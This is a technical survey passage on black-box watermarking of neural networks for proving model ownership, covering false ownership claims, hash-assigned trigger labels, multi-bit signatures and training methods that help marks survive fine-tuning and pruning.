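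Their remedy, null embedding, makes ordinary accuracy depend on the owner's mark, so that adding another mark breaks the model. The owner chooses a small block of black and white pixels, 6 by 6 in most of the experiments, and trains the network from the start to satisfy

$$F(x \oplus p) = y, \qquad F(x \oplus \bar p) = y_W$$

Here $x \oplus p$ is an image $x$ with the pattern $p$ added, $\bar p$ is the same pattern with black and white swapped, $y$ is the image's true class and $y_W$ is a fixed wrong label. The network must ignore $p$ and output $y$, but always output $y_W$ when $\bar p$ is added. White pixels in the patterns have the value 2,000 and black ones −2,000, while ordinary image pixels range from 0 to 1. Li, Wenger and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore such extreme values constrains everything else the network learns, so training it to ignore a different pattern disrupts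 ordinary classification.

Their experiments support this. Across six tasks, the same kind of piracy cut ordinary accuracy from 87–99 percent to 11–36 percent, and the pirate's mark still failed the test. A hundred passes of training did not restore accuracy. On the digit task, adding a second pattern and restoring accuracy took about ten times as much training as building a new network. The owner's mark lowered accuracy by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by less on the other tasks.

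The networks in these experiments were fairly small. *Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking by Block-Wise Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2021) notes that nobody had confirmed that the method works on large residual networks, which are standard for image classification. Pixels with a value of 2,000 are also conspicuous, and a service that accepts only ordinary image files would reject or clip them.

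### Errors that independent models share

Adi and colleagues prove four properties, including non-trivial ownership, which was supposed to rule out ownership claims prepared before a network exists. The proof assumes that an attacker cannot predict the errors the network will make.

That assumption is reasonable for ordinary inputs drawn at random, but an attacker can choose inputs on which networks err. Answers on inputs without a correct class are not reliably random either, since networks trained separately for the same task may well agree on a strange image. An attacker who predicted the answers correctly does not need to change the committed labels later.

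Errors are predictable because adversarial examples made for one network often transfer to others. Adi and colleagues knew this and criticised frontier stitching for depending on it, but they left it out of their own security analysis. In *ROSE*, Kallas and Furon (2022) call the omission strange. They also point out that no experiment supports Adi and colleagues' claim that choosing triggers and labels at random makes gradient-based attacks "extremely hard". Random choice also doesn't protect against an accuser who only pretends to choose at random.

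Liu and colleagues base a general argument on this gap. If an accuser commits to altered photographs on which independently trained networks make the same error, the accuser's own model will pass the judge's test without a watermark, and so will many innocent models. They conclude that preventing such claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples, which remains an open problem. Frontier stitching is even easier to abuse because its assigned labels are correct. An accuser could submit ordinary photographs that any accurate model classifies correctly.

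### Where the judge sets the threshold

The success of a false claim depends on the decision threshold. Liu and colleagues have the judge mark a model, make a trigger set for it, and choose one of three thresholds before hearing any claims:

- The independent threshold is the highest trigger accuracy among several independent models. It is low, so few thieves escape, but an innocent model can exceed it by chance.
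- The extracted threshold is the lowest trigger accuracy among several copies of the judge's marked model. It is high, which makes false claims harder but lets a thief escape by damaging the mark a little more. Despite the name, the copies in the experiments were versions of the marked model fine-tuned on its own answers, which stay closer to the original than a newly trained network would.
- The mixed threshold is the average of the two kinds of model, and Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible choice.

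Each false claim in the tests used 100 triggers. In the results below, the accuser's model and the suspect model had different architectures and training data. The DAWN scheme plants its watermark by giving wrong answers to a small share of customers' queries.

| Scheme | Task | Independent threshold (%) | Mixed threshold (%) | Extracted threshold (%) | False claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
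| Adi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Adi and colleagues | ImageNet, ten classes | 15.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 | 72.6 |
| Adi and colleagues | Amazon Rekognition | 25.7 | 42.4 | 59.0 | 68.4 |
| Blind watermark | CIFAR-10 | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| Blind watermark | ImageNet, ten classes | 30.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 72.6 |
| Blind watermark | Amazon Rekognition | 55.0 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
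| DAWN | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |

Every false claim exceeded the mixed threshold, including those against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service whose architecture and training data Liu and colleagues did not know. The service had to recognise a facial attribute with only two possible answers, and the altered photographs made it give the wrong one about two times in three.

Liu and colleagues say that only the blind watermark resisted under the extracted threshold, which it did on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But their own figures show that DAWN also resisted in the CIFAR-10 test above, although it failed when the two models shared an architecture or training data.

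The blind watermark's resistance has little practical value. Its extracted threshold is 100 percent because the judge's fine-tuned copies matched every trigger, so a suspect model that misses even one trigger is not identified as stolen. A thief could easily cause a miss by fine-tuning, which erased most of this watermark in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test.

False claims also take few resources. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with 75.0 percent accuracy was enough to pass every scheme's mixed threshold against a suspect model with 86.3 percent accuracy. Making the trigger set took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, plus three hours to train ten supporting models. The accuser needs data similar to the suspect's, so models trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim falsely.

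### Checks by the judge and the suspect

One solution is for the judge to generate the triggers. If the triggers are abstract images, the judge can generate the images and labels at random and give them to the owner before training, so a dishonest accuser cannot choose them. But every owner would have to involve the judge for every model, although few models end up in a dispute. The judge would also hold every owner's triggers, and a single leak could expose them all. DAWN cannot use this method because its triggers come from customers' queries.

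Alternatively, the judge can train several independent models and run the accuser's triggers on them. If those models also give the claimed outputs, the triggers do not show copying and the judge rejects the claim. The check requires no work before a dispute. It can catch false claims made in advance because they depend on triggers that also work on independently trained models. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser who can file many claims could learn how the judge's models respond and design triggers that work on the suspect's model but not on the judge's. They recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The check also fails when the suspect has no dated commitment, because the accuser can then tailor the triggers to the suspect's model.

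A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the marking procedure would not help against false ownership claims based on watermarks. The accuser selects the images that the procedure starts with, and the proof cannot show that the accuser selected them honestly.

Developers can also protect themselves with adversarial training, which trains a model on altered images so that such images fool it less often. In a CIFAR-10 test by Liu and colleagues, this cut the false match from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, which is below the extracted threshold for Adi and colleagues' scheme but above the mixed threshold of 29 percent. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 percent, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. Innocent developers would have to accept these drawbacks even if nobody ever accused them. An accuser can respond by altering the images more strongly, although a judge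 may then notice the changes.

### Labels that the accuser cannot choose

If a hash function sets the trigger labels, the accuser cannot choose them, and the judge does not have to be involved in every model. In *ROSE*, the owner selects ordinary training images as triggers and computes their labels from the images and a secret key. The judge later repeats the computation.

It matters how the owner applies the hash. If each label depends only on its own image, a forger can make tiny changes to one image at a time until the hash produces the desired label. With $C$ classes, this takes about $C$ attempts per trigger. Kallas and Furon therefore hash all the images together, so that changing one pixel redraws every label. A forger then needs a whole set that passes at once. If $m$ matches are enough to pass and $M$ is the number of matches with random labels, the expected number of attempts is

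$$\frac{1}{\Pr(M \ge m)}$$

Kallas and Furon designed hash-assigned labels to prevent forging after the fact, but they should also work against claims made in advance. Knowing that most networks will classify an image as "frog" does not help an accuser unless the hash also assigns "frog". The labels are effectively random, as the binomial test requires, even if the accuser is dishonest.

The protection depends on a strict threshold. Under the DeepSigns rule of 8 matches in 20, a forger targeting a ten-class model would need only about 2,400 attempts. Raising that to $2^{80}$ would require a threshold of 51 matches out of 100, or 75 out of 200. Intact marks can easily meet such a standard. For example, Kallas and Furon's digit classifier matched 33 of 40 triggers, which random labels would do with a probability of about $2^{-86}$. A copy that has lost most of its triggers would fail, and lowering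 the threshold to detect such copies would also make forgery easier.

*Solving the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2022) also uses ordinary training images, mainly so that a thief's filter cannot recognise them. Each label depends on the owner's key, its own image and all earlier images in the list. The owner publishes the key in advance, along with a single hash that fixes the whole list. In a dispute, the owner submits the images in random order and reveals the correct order only after the judge has recorded the answers.

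Li, Wang and Zhu prove that the probability of a false match falls exponentially with the number of triggers, but the proof assumes that matches occur independently and by chance. An accuser can instead select images that produce matches before publishing them. Later images do not affect earlier labels, so the accuser can choose the images one at a time, trying about $C$ candidates for each, where $C$ is the number of classes. For 100 triggers and ten classes, that is roughly 1,000 candidates, whereas searching for a full set of matches all at once would be infeasible. The verification procedure also does not require the labels to be wrong, so the accuser could keep photographs whose computed label happens to be correct. Hashing all the images together would prevent the accuser from choosing them one at a time.

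*Chain & Hash*, the scheme for language models, hashes its questions together. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, calculate that a forger would have a probability of at most $256^{-10}$ of guessing all ten answers. But two matches are enough to pass, so if a model's answers are all on the scheme's list, a forger would need to try only about 1,500 variations of the question set. They settle competing claims in favor of whoever can show a valid mark on the earliest public version of the model, which helps only if the real owner's version is public.

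Null embedding gives the accuser even less to choose. The owner signs a text containing their identity and the date, and hash functions convert the signature into the pattern, its position and the label $y_W$. The judge checks the signature and adds the pattern to the judge's own images. Li, Wenger and colleagues tested 1,000 random patterns on unmarked networks for each task, and none passed. Liu and colleagues list null embedding among the schemes open to false claims, but they did not test it, and their argument requires the accuser to supply altered images.

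TOPMark uses a hash only to decide how to group the lower-ranked classes. The owner still chooses a bit, 0 or 1, for each trigger. Independent models may rank the lower classes similarly, as well as make the same errors. For example, a network that recognises a dog will usually rank "cat" above "truck". An accuser could choose bits that match such common rankings. Computing the bits from a joint hash of the triggers should prevent this. The experiments by Hu and colleagues cover attempts to remove the mark, but not dishonest accusers.

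Fingerprints have a similar weakness, even though the owner plants nothing in the model. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, made false claims using images so easy that independent models all classify them correctly with high confidence. Under one existing test on dog photographs, these images reduced the average distance between independent models and the accuser's model from 0.131 to 0.093, which was less than the 0.108 average for real copies. *FIT-Print* requires the suspect model's responses to match a specific target signature, so general agreement between two models is not enough. In their tests, this stopped every false claim and still identified every copy.

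## Encoding an owner's signature in trigger responses

With a multi-bit mark, the owner can query a suspect model and read a name or other message from its answers without knowing the message beforehand.

### How much the answers can carry

A label from $C$ classes carries at most $\log_2 C$ bits, so 100 triggers on a ten-class model can encode at most about 332 bits, enough for 41 characters of text at 8 bits each.

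Wrong answers lower the ceiling. Suppose a damaged copy gives the wrong label on a share $e$ of the triggers, and the errors fall evenly on the other classes. By a standard result of information theory, each answer can then reliably carry at most

$$\log_2 C - H_2(e) - e\,\log_2(C-1)$$

bits, where $H_2(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. For 100 triggers and ten classes, that leaves 254 bits at an error rate of 10 percent and 74 bits at 50 percent. At 90 percent, the rate expected by chance, nothing is left.

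These figures assume that the owner can choose any label for any trigger. If the triggers look like ordinary data, choosing their labels freely can reduce accuracy, a conflict that Hu and colleagues describe with their bound. An image generator's response can hold far more of a signature because it is a whole picture. *The Stable Signature* (2023), for example, trains a generator to hide the same message in every image it produces.

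### A signature in the trigger

Guo and Potkonjak (2018), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Systems*, use an $n$-bit signature to determine a faint pattern $m$, which the owner adds to some training images as $x' = x + \alpha m$. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* describes one version, in which a pseudorandom bit sequence changes pixels at random positions. The strength $\alpha$ is low enough to keep the pattern invisible but high enough for the network to detect it. The owner trains the network on unsigned images, then fine-tunes it to give the signed ones predefined labels that differ from the originals. An unmarked network should label the signed images as if they were unsigned.

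In their later work on evolved patterns, Guo and Potkonjak used a CIFAR-10 key of 64 coloured pixels that encodes 128 bits. Anyone with the key can decode it by reading the pixels left to right and top to bottom.

Although Boenisch classifies the 2018 scheme as multi-bit, the signature is in the images the owner submits, and the model's answers show only whether it responds to them. The logo in the blind watermark has the same limitation. To find an unknown signature, the owner would have to try candidates one at a time, which is practical for a few hundred customers but not for all $2^{128}$ possible keys.

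### BlackMarks

Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019), in *BlackMarks*, put the message in the answers. They start with a finished network and a string of bits:

1. Run training images through the network, average the final-layer scores for each class, and sort the classes into two groups with similar averages. One group means 0 and the other means 1. On CIFAR-10, such a grouping can separate vehicles from animals.
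2. For each 0 in the message, take an image from a class in the 0 group and alter it until the network puts it in a chosen class from the 1 group. For each 1, do the reverse. Label each altered image with its original class, and make ten times as many as the message needs.
3. Fine-tune the network on these images and ordinary data for 15 passes, at a tenth of the original learning rate. An extra loss term penalises decoded bits that differ from the message.
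4. Keep the images that the marked network classifies correctly but that the original network and three fine-tuned versions of it misclassify. Draw the final triggers from these at random, one per bit.

To decode the message, the owner sends the triggers in order and notes which group each answer belongs to. The bit error rate is the share of decoded bits that differ from the owner's message, and the owner can claim the model only if this rate is zero.

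| Dataset | Accuracy, unmarked (%) | Accuracy with 20 / 30 / 50 bits (%) | Wrong bits out of 50, marked and then fine-tuned | Wrong bits out of 50, six unmarked networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.44 | 99.44 / 99.46 / 99.42 | 0 | 4–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.09 | 92.10 / 92.28 / 92.19 | 0 | 7–36 |
| ImageNet | 56.39 | 56.28 / 56.31 / 56.36 | 0 | 1–23 |

The mark barely affects accuracy. Unmarked networks should get about half the bits wrong, as Chen and colleagues found in their 2018 comparison for marks stored in the weights. But here, one unmarked ImageNet network got 49 of the 50 bits right. If each bit had matched with probability 1/2, the probability of a result that good would be about $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$, so a binomial test would have falsely identified this network as a copy.

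The likely cause is that BlackMarks, like frontier stitching, assigns correct labels. Any network that classifies the altered images correctly will produce the owner's message. Step 4 removes some triggers that work on other networks, but it checks only networks derived from the owner's. Requiring zero errors prevented false accusations in these tests, but it also lets a thief defeat the claim by changing one bit of the message, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

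Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation as a Watermark*, object that an adversary can rearrange the triggers to produce any bit string. This works even on an unmarked model, since an accuser can order photographs of cars and dogs so that any accurate classifier's labels spell the accuser's name. A dated commitment doesn't prevent this, just as it doesn't prevent other claims made in advance, but combining the message with a joint hash of the images would make it harder.

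### Reading a message from feature attributions

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's answer. Shao and colleagues hide the message in these estimates, so the model can still label the trigger correctly. They adapt LIME, a widely used attribution method that needs only queries. To read $k$ bits from one trigger image, the owner takes these steps:

1. Divide the image into $k$ parts and make $c$ copies with some parts blacked out. Record the copies in a matrix $M$, with one row per copy, a 1 for each visible part and a 0 for each hidden one.
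2. Send the copies to the suspect model and collect the probabilities it gives for the correct class in a vector $v$.
3. Estimate each part's contribution with ridge regression, a form of linear regression in which a constant $\lambda$ stabilises the result:
$$W = (M^{\top}M + \lambda I)^{-1}M^{\top}v$$
4. Read a 1 where $W_i$ is zero or positive and a 0 where it is negative.

By default, the owner makes $k$ copies and hides one part in each, so a 64-bit message takes 64 queries. With these masks and a very small $\lambda$, the regression reduces to a simple comparison. $W_i$ is positive when

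$$v_i < \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j$$

The right-hand side is slightly above the average probability, so a part encodes a 0 if the model is clearly more confident than average when that part is hidden, and a 1 otherwise.

The owner plants the message by fine-tuning the model with the correct labels and an extra loss term, $\sum_i \max(0, \varepsilon - W_i b_i)$, where $b_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the bit. This term pushes each $W_i$ to have the same sign as $b_i$ and to be at least $\varepsilon$ from zero. Shao and colleagues tried six kinds of trigger image, and the ranges below cover all six.

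| Dataset | Message length (bits) | Accuracy, unmarked (%) | Accuracy, marked (%) | Bits read correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 90.54 | 90.37–90.53 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 90.54 | 89.04–90.47 | 98.9–100 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 64 | 76.38 | 75.76–76.04 | 100 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1,024 | 76.38 | 72.84–76.22 | 99.9–100 |

On ImageNet, the largest losses came from photographs with a patch or black border added. The limit for this network was somewhere above 3,025 bits. At 3,025 bits, 96.2 percent of the bits were still correct, but at 3,600 only 60.5 percent were. The method also works on text generators. Embedding a 128-bit message in GPT-2 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 43.33 to 51.09 on one dataset.

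Shao and colleagues call their method harmless and report that it scores nearly 10 points higher than backdoor marks with 1,024 triggers. Most of that gap arises because the score includes the triggers as test images and treats each successful backdoor trigger as an error. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images alone, their method was slightly more accurate with noise triggers (90.39 against 90.19 percent) and less accurate with patches (89.04 against 90.03 percent). The model can also mislabel the masked copies, although adding them to the training data brought accuracy on them to 99 percent.

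If the suspect service returns only labels, the owner learns much less from each query. For a 256-bit message, training and reading with 256 masked copies recovered 56.6 percent of the bits, hardly better than guessing. Using 1,024 copies recovered 73.4 percent, and using 4,096 recovered 94.5 percent. A 73.4 percent match is overwhelming evidence if the message is random and the owner already knows it. But at that error rate, the capacity formula with $C = 2$ allows only about 42 bits of unknown message. The extra queries cost little, but a thief could easily notice thousands of near-identical images.

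*StealthMark* (2026) applies feature attribution to models that outline structures in medical images. It first checks for the mark with a yes-or-no detector and then produces a QR code from the attributions, on the grounds that the detector's result alone would not be persuasive.

### Matching a 64-bit message

Suppose an owner assigns a random 64-bit message to a model, with one bit per trigger, and the message decoded from a suspect differs in 6 places. An independent model matches each random bit with probability 1/2, so the probability of 6 or fewer differences is

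$$\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{j=0}^{6}\binom{64}{j} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-12}$$

The last column below applies the Bonferroni correction for an owner who has issued 10,000 copies with different messages.

| Wrong bits allowed | False match with one message | False match with any of 10,000 messages, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.4 \times 10^{-20}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 6 | $4.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
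| 12 | $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0023 |
| 16 | $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.39 |

*Pixel Seal* (2025), a watermark for images, uses the same kind of calculation and lists as an advantage that the owner doesn't have to measure the false-positive rate on unmarked images. For models, the calculation is exact only if the owner draws the message at random and, unlike BlackMarks, doesn't choose triggers to fit it. A name or logo has predictable bits, so the owner should encrypt it first. Alternatively, the owner can measure how often independent models match the message. *ACTIVEMARK* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) does this for a 32-bit mark in image encoders and allows 5 wrong bits per image.

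An owner who already knows the message can count the differences. If the message is unknown, 6 errors turn it into a different message, and the owner cannot tell. An error-correcting code solves this by using only strings that differ from one another in many places, so a damaged string is still closest to the original. One standard code, an extended BCH code, corrects any 6 errors in 64 bits but leaves only 30 bits for the message. To keep all 64 message bits, the owner needs more triggers. Another BCH code does this with 127 triggers and corrects up to 10 errors.

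Error correction makes a message readable despite errors, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence. The 30-bit version has about a billion valid messages, and about 1 in 200 random strings lies within 6 errors of one of them. The owner should therefore accept only messages that belong to copies they issued.

### When a message is worth having

For proving ownership of a single model, a zero-bit mark is simpler and survives more damage. Suppose the owner gives the same 64 triggers random labels from ten classes and publishes a dated commitment that includes the owner's name. An independent model matches each label with probability 1/10 instead of 1/2, so 28 matching labels out of 64 are at least as strong evidence as 58 matching bits. The claim therefore succeeds even if a thief has erased more than half the mark.

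An owner who encodes a message still needs a commitment. When Shao and colleagues planted a second message in a marked ImageNet model, they could read 81.5 percent of the second message's bits and 89.9 percent of the original's. They recommend registering the watermark and the model with a trusted third party, with a timestamp. They also calculate that a forger has a $1/2^k$ chance of matching a $k$-bit message, but this assumes that the forger picks trigger images at random and has already committed to a message.

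A message is useful when the owner has issued many copies and wants to know which one leaked. In *Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications*, Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens consider models installed on customers' phones and other devices. If each customer's copy had its own trigger set, the owner would have to query a suspect model with every set. With 20 triggers for each of 10,000 customers, that would take 200,000 queries. Leroux and colleagues instead use the same 30 triggers for every copy and vary the answers from copy to copy.

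They group the classes as in BlackMarks. To make each trigger, they average two training images from different groups and adjust the result until the network gives high scores to both classes. A little fine-tuning can then make the network choose either class, so each copy takes only 2 to 47 seconds to mark. The mark lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 91.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 79.5 to 77.5 percent on ImageNet, larger drops than BlackMarks caused.

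Thirty bits allow about a billion different messages, but only if no bit changes. Fine-tuning changed up to 3 bits, and a 30-bit code that corrects any 3 errors can distinguish at most about 237,000 customers. Replacing the last layer with random weights and retraining the ImageNet network changed up to 10 bits, and a 30-bit code that corrects any 10 errors can distinguish at most two customers. Leroux and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, which would require many more triggers for this kind of attack.

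*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) adds redundancy by giving each of 10 bits its own pattern trigger. The owner tests each pattern on a set of inputs and counts the bit as present if the expected response appears often enough. A few wrong answers therefore don't change the result, but ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 copies.

Even a perfectly decoded message identifies only the leaked copy, not who leaked it. An intruder might have taken it from the customer's device, or an owner who keeps the marked copies might have released it.

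## Training a mark to survive fine-tuning and pruning

Extra triggers and error correction help an owner recognise a damaged mark, and the owner can also train the network so that a thief's changes damage the mark less. Ordinary training leaves much room for improvement. When Lee and colleagues attacked 11 trigger-set schemes with six existing removal methods, every scheme failed against at least two.

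### Why further training erodes a mark

When a thief fine-tunes the model on ordinary data, the loss no longer includes the trigger term. Nothing then corrects updates that disrupt the model's outputs on the triggers, so the weights those outputs depend on drift until the outputs change.

In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how far a network's weights must move to remove its mark, as a fraction of the original weight vector's length. Forty steps of fine-tuning moved the weights of a marked network by 0.14 and removed most of its trigger responses, while its ordinary accuracy stayed high. Moving the weights in the direction that most increases the trigger loss removed nearly all of the responses at a distance of only 0.03. Many accurate networks without the mark therefore lie close to the marked one, and fine-tuning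 can remove the mark by reaching any of them.

### Placing the mark in large weights

Pruning usually sets the smallest weights to zero, so a mark that depends on large weights should survive it. Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, first train the network normally. They then replace each weight $\theta_i$ in a layer's computation with

$$\theta_i \cdot \frac{e^{T|\theta_i|}}{\max_j e^{T|\theta_j|}}$$

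and train again on the ordinary data and the triggers together. The largest weight in the layer keeps its value and all the others shrink. With their setting of $T = 2$, in a layer whose largest weight is 1, a weight of 0.1 acts like 0.017. The largest weight then has 60 times its influence instead of 10 times, so the network has to learn the triggers mainly through large weights. The effect is much weaker in a layer of small weights. If the largest is 0.1, no weight shrinks by more than 18 percent.

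Their triggers are 30 ordinary training images with wrong labels. They avoided logos because a thief can pass suspicious queries through an autoencoder, which tends to remove anything added to an image. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder cut trigger accuracy for a grey "TEST" logo from 100 to 7 percent. Unaltered photographs have no added mark to remove, but in preliminary tests without exponential weighting, pruning or retraining removed such triggers almost immediately.

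Namba and Sakuma gave the thief at most a tenth of the training images. The thief pruned up to 90 percent of the weights, choosing the share that hurt the mark most, and retrained the network for ten passes. With 20 queries, the AUC was 1 on all four image tasks, so the pruned copy always scored higher than an unmarked network. With 5 queries, the lowest AUC was about 0.85.

This measure is easy to satisfy because an unmarked network that recognises a dog will almost never give the assigned wrong label. Even a copy that matched only 6 of 20 triggers would stand out, so the results show that the mark remained detectable but not how much of it survived.

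### A guarantee within a fixed distance

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, wanted a mark that no attack could remove without moving the weights by more than a known distance. During training, they add random noise to the weights, compute the gradient of the trigger loss at the noisy weights, and average it over many draws before updating the real weights. They raise the noise in steps, because adding a large amount at once makes training unstable. The network learns to keep giving the trigger answers when its weights change slightly.

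The guarantee applies to a special test. The judge makes many copies of the suspect network, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of each copy, and takes the median of their trigger accuracies. Call this median $m(\theta)$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and let $q_s(\theta)$ be the score that a share $s$ of the noisy copies do not exceed. For every change $\delta$ to the weights whose length is less than $\varepsilon$,

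$$m(\theta + \delta) \ge q_s(\theta), \qquad s = \Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, $s$ is 0.16. The owner finds the score at the 16th percentile of the marked network's noisy copies, and no thief who moves the weights by less than 1 can push the median below it.

The proof uses a bound on how much an event's probability can change when the centre of Gaussian noise shifts. If the event has probability $s$ when the noise is centred on $\theta$, moving the centre by at most $\varepsilon$ raises that probability to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(s) + \varepsilon/\sigma)$. If the owner's network, under this noise, has trigger accuracy below some value $y$ with probability at most $\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$, then after the thief's change that probability is at most $\Phi(0)$, or one half. The median trigger accuracy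 is therefore still at least $y$.

This holds for any method of changing the weights, including attacks not yet invented. The owner has to estimate the percentile by sampling, so the computed bound holds with a chosen level of confidence. Bansal and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies for this estimate.

### How far the guarantee reaches

On CIFAR-10 with a logo trigger, the certified trigger accuracy was 100 percent at a weight distance of 0.6, 93 percent at 0.8, 51 percent at 1.0 and 5 percent at 1.2. Fine-tuning moves the weights much further than any of these distances.

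| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | Distance after one pass | Distance after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 2.85 | 8.45 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 19.93 | 45.73 |

If it moved at a steady pace, the thief's model would leave the region of radius 1 after about a third of a pass at the lower rate and a twentieth of a pass at the higher one. More noise extends the certificate a little. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.2 increased certified trigger accuracy at a distance of 1.0 from 51 to 98 percent, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.0 to 84.2 percent.

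A certificate covering distances of 20 or more would be very useful, because fine-tuned networks remain accurate that far out. Bansal and colleagues argue that certifying a distance above 1.8 would be meaningless, because an attack on the weights could reduce the network's ordinary accuracy to 8 percent within that distance. But a thief would avoid the harmful direction used in that attack and look for one that preserves accuracy. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are small compared with what an unrestricted attacker can do.

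Distance is also an imperfect measure of how much a network has changed. If batch normalisation follows a layer, a thief can divide that layer's weights by ten and adjust the stored averages with almost no effect on the network's answers. The judge's noise would then be ten times larger relative to the weights, so the judge would have to undo such rescaling before running the test.

In practice, the median test kept working well beyond the certified distance. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at the higher learning rate, it still measured a trigger accuracy of 100 percent. But the judge needs the suspect model's weights to add the noise. With queries alone, the judge would have measured 10.9 percent. An ordinary logo mark kept 14.1 percent under the same attack, so noisy training did not help the query test here.

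The median test is vulnerable to an attack that gives the last layer new random weights and retrains only that layer. This attack reduced the median to zero in about half a minute, but the query test still gave 100 percent. None of 11 other attacks defeated both tests within an hour, roughly the time needed to train a new network. Weight pruning affected neither test.

The certificate also covers only the risk of missing a copy. Bansal and colleagues assume that independent models rarely match the triggers, and they do not report how unmarked networks score on the median test. Their triggers all share one label, so an unmarked network could match them all if noise made it give that label to every input.

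### Certificates for other kinds of distance

The certificate measures changes to the weights by their $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Small changes to every weight can therefore add up to a large distance. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a distance of 1 allows a uniform change of only 0.0003 per weight.

In *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out that Gaussian smoothing gives no meaningful certificate in large networks for $\ell_p$ norms with $p$ above 2. These norms give more weight to the largest individual changes, and $\ell_\infty$ counts only the largest. Ren and colleagues instead smooth with mollifiers, which are functions used to even out irregular ones. Their certified distance does not depend on the number of weights and covers every $p$ from 1 to infinity.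 They also approximate the smoothed result with a partial differential equation, which avoids much of the sampling.

This theorem, too, is about weight distance, so it offers no protection against a thief who moves the weights further than the certified amount, whichever norm the owner chooses. Researchers have since also developed certified marks for image generators.

### Training against the worst nearby change

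Random noise rarely points in the direction that destroys a mark fastest. Gan and colleagues search for that direction during training and repair the damage they find. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \Big[ L(\theta, D) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\|\theta\|} L(\theta + \delta, D_W) \Big]$$

Here $D$ is the ordinary data, $D_W$ is the trigger set and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the trigger term. The inner maximum is the highest trigger loss at any nearby weights, and the outer minimum trains the network to give the correct trigger outputs even at those weights. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible, so each update takes a single step of length $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ in the direction that increases the trigger loss fastest. The update then computes the trigger gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights.

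On its own, this made the mark weaker. After fine-tuning, trigger accuracy for a logo on CIFAR-10 was 24.2 percent, compared with 56.8 percent with ordinary training. Gan and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalisation. Their batches of triggers produced different averages from the ordinary images a thief uses, so they were defending the network under the wrong conditions. When they normalised the triggers with averages from ordinary images, trigger accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 96.6 percent.

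They compared their method with three others under a fairly strong attack. The thief had a fifth of the original training data and fine-tuned for 30 passes, starting at a learning rate of 0.05. The table gives the trigger accuracy after the attack, in percent.

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary training | Exponential weighting | Certified training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, logo | 56.8 | 55.1 | 27.0 | 96.6 |
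| CIFAR-10, noise | 28.4 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated images | 18.8 | 71.5 | 9.5 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100, logo | 19.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 60.5 | 10.7 | 24.4 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated images | 6.8 | 27.7 | 0.3 | 97.4 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, logo | 22.2 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 57.6 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, noise | 9.5 | 3.6 | 15.4 | 33.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, unrelated images | 47.4 | 33.6 | 38.9 | 94.0 |

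Exponential weighting beat ordinary training in only two of the nine rows, and certified training did so in only one. These results don't contradict the original claims, because Namba and Sakuma used individually relabelled photographs and a thief with less data, and the certificate of Bansal and colleagues applies to the median test, which Gan and colleagues left out because it needs the suspect's weights. But the comparison shows that neither method reliably protects a mark that the owner can check only through queries. Gan and colleagues were promoting their own method, but its lead is large in most rows.

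Worst-case training protects triggers less consistently against fine-pruning, which removes the neurons that ordinary images activate least and then fine-tunes the rest. On CIFAR-10, at least 75 percent of every kind of trigger survived. On the ImageNet subset, 82 percent of the unrelated images survived, but only 21 percent of the logo triggers and 12 percent of the noise triggers did.

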